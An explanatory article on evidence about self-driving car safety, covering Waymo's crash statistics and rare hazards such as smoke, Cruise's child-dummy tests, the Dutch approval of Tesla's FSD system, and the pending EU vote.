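The study provides very little evidence about smoke. Suppose one mile in 100,000 passes through heavy smoke, so that Waymo's 50 million miles included 500 such miles. If the cars had crashed once in every 100 miles of smoke, nearly 8,000 times their average rate, that would have added only five crashes and lowered the 68% reduction to 66%. Even if the cars had no crashes in those 500 miles, that would rule out only crash rates above about one in 170 miles.

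The true number of miles driven in smoke could be much higher or lower, and IIHS gives no separate crash rate for smoke or fog. A company that suspends its service during wildfires would have even fewer such miles in its record. That may be a sensible precaution, but the record can't show what would happen if a car unexpectedly drove into smoke.

Crash rates also become available only after a delay. The researchers classified incident reports by hand, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. Their data end in 2024. A software update since then could have changed how the cars behave in smoke without visibly changing the overall crash rate for years.

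### Should a rare hazard delay deployment?

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, said in response to the study that people should judge driverless cars by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" and not by a single viral video. There is a good argument for this. At the rates in the study, human drivers would have 406 crashes over 100 million miles and Waymo's cars would have 128. Under the invented smoke figures above, smoke would add ten. Keeping the cars off the road until they could handle smoke would avoid those ten crashes but allow 278 others.

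Critics can accept this arithmetic and still object, because a company rarely has to choose between a fleet with a known fault and no fleet at all. It could keep its cars away from fires, avoid most of the ten smoke crashes and still prevent the other 278. Zoox, for example, updated its whole fleet within a month of the smoke event. A company that knows about a hazard and can easily fix it should do so, even if its average safety record is good.

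An average can also hide who bears the risk. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, which benefits the people in those vehicles. But a child near a burning building could be in more danger from a self-driving car than from a human driver.

Every car has known weaknesses, and a rule that companies must fix them all before operating would keep even very safe cars off the road. It makes more sense to use overall risk to decide whether a fleet may operate, and known hazards to decide where, when and with what precautions. The cost and delay of each fix should be in proportion to the harm it would prevent. This approach also requires a good estimate of overall risk. A new company can't use Waymo's, since Teoh and colleagues say their results apply only to the driverless vehicles they studied.

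### Cruise's tests with child dummies

In 2023 The Intercept, an investigative news site, obtained internal reports from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The reports showed that Cruise knew its cars had trouble detecting children but kept the cars on the road, according to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*. In one test drive, the software recognised a child-sized dummy, but the car's mirror still hit it at 28 mph (45 km/h).

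The car detected the dummy, so a detection test would have counted that run as a success. But the car failed at a later step, perhaps because it tried to pass the dummy and left too little room. A developer therefore can't use a high detection score as evidence that its cars avoid children.

Cruise acknowledged problems with tracking children at the roadside in simulations. It said it had resolved them during testing, but didn't say how. A spokesperson later estimated the risk at one potential collision with a child per 300 million miles of fleet driving, and said that Cruise had since improved on this and that its cars had never hit a child on the road.

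Cruise could not have confirmed its estimate of one collision with a child per 300 million miles just by counting collisions. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than that, it would have needed to drive about 900 million miles without hitting a child. The estimate presumably relied on simulations and on assumptions about how often its cars would encounter children, and outsiders would need to see both to judge it.

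Cruise therefore had a worrying test result and a reassuring estimate, and neither settled whether its cars should stay on the road. A rule set in advance could have settled this, for example by banning driving near schools until the car passed a fixed number of test runs with dummies. Cruise did not mention such a rule in its statements. California did suspend Cruise's driverless operations that autumn, but over allegations that the company had withheld footage of a collision with a pedestrian.

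### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised) on 10 April 2026, the first such approval in Europe. Because parts of the system don't comply with UN Regulation 171, Tesla needed an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval rules. According to Traficom, Finland's transport agency, an applicant for this exemption must demonstrate at least the level of safety that the current requirements provide.

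Tesla's public evidence is on its *Article 39* dashboard. The table shows the main results and what limits their use for judging how safely the cars handle hidden children or poor visibility.

| Evidence | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| North American customers' cars, compared with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features | 40–69% lower rates of major collisions | No control for weather, lighting or traffic |
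| 793,000 miles with Tesla's test fleet in eight European countries | No collisions due to FSD's performance | Engineering drivers supervised the cars |
| More than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six European cities | Over 99% passed, with no safety-critical events | The tests centre on fixed features such as crossings and traffic lights |

Tesla acknowledges that drivers' choices about when to use FSD could affect the first comparison. Suppose FSD and human drivers both have one crash per million miles in clear weather and ten in fog. If 1% of FSD miles and 5% of manual miles are in fog, FSD will average 1.09 crashes per million miles and manual driving 1.45. FSD would appear 25% safer only because drivers use it less in fog. This effect wouldn't explain a 69% difference by itself, but it could hide poor performance in fog.

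The European study recorded no collisions in 793,000 miles, but this rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3.8 collisions per million miles. That limit is close to the human rate in the IIHS study, although the two studies count different kinds of crash.

RDW says it ran its own tests rather than simply accepting Tesla's figures. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by the authority and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in "extreme" weather. The document gives no results for that weather, so readers can't tell whether it included fog, how thick any fog was or what the car did. RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". It published this in June, before the cars had driven with it through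 a Dutch autumn or winter, when fog is more common.

RDW has not published its full reasoning, which it says contains commercially sensitive information. Internet Info Agency's *Tesla Seeks to Keep FSD Safety Data Confidential; European Regulators Refuse* (2026) reports that Tesla asked RDW in April 2025 to confirm that it would "never" disclose documents about FSD. RDW says the decision to withhold them was its own. Lambert's *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (2026) reports that Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill. Tesla's pressure makes independent scrutiny of the results more important, though it doesn't prove that RDW gave in.

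### Objections from safety researchers

Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) describes problems with a different set of Tesla statistics. Tesla told Swedish regulators that cars using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. Its calculation compared crashes that set off airbags in Teslas with a national rate that included much milder crashes, and it compared Teslas with the average American car, which is much older. The dashboard avoids most of this problem by comparing Teslas with other Teslas.

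RDW told Reuters that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics". Sterling's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval* reports that the minister also denied that RDW had based its approval on Tesla's statistics.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, wants to see the evidence behind RDW's claim that correct use of the system makes "a positive contribution to road safety". In its questions to RDW, ETSC argued that research has found no convincing evidence of benefits beyond those of emergency braking and other crash-avoidance systems that EU law already requires. Tesla's dashboard addresses this point, because the manually driven cars in its comparison have active safety features. But outsiders would need the underlying data to check how much of the difference comes from weather, traffic or the choice of roads.

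In a letter for national ministers, ETSC also asks why European countries should adopt a system that US authorities are investigating. RDW's answer, from its first statement on the approval, is that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable. If so, both the American crashes and the favourable North American collision rates on Tesla's dashboard are weaker evidence about the European version's safety. The claim that it is safe would then have to depend mostly on the European tests, and RDW has published few of their results.

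### The EU vote

For approval across the EU, Tesla needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member countries, representing 65% of the EU's population. Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, reports that Italy became the 12th country to back FSD in November. Those 12 countries have less than a third of the EU's population, so adding three small countries would not be enough. Even with Germany, the total would be just under half.

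Two committee meetings ended without a vote, and the European Commission moved the next meeting from 1 to 15 December. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, said only that a vote on 15 December was possible. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Germany's transport minister supports fast approval. Germany had objected to the name "Full Self-Driving", and Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

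France and Sweden have withheld support for Tesla FSD because it can exceed speed limits. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that RDW approved a lower margin on 3 November. In a 30 km/h street, this would reduce the maximum speed the system allows from 45 km/h to 33 km/h. By the stopping formula, a car travelling at 33 km/h could just stop for a hidden child who appears 10 m ahead, but at 45 km/h it would hit the child at about 35 km/h.
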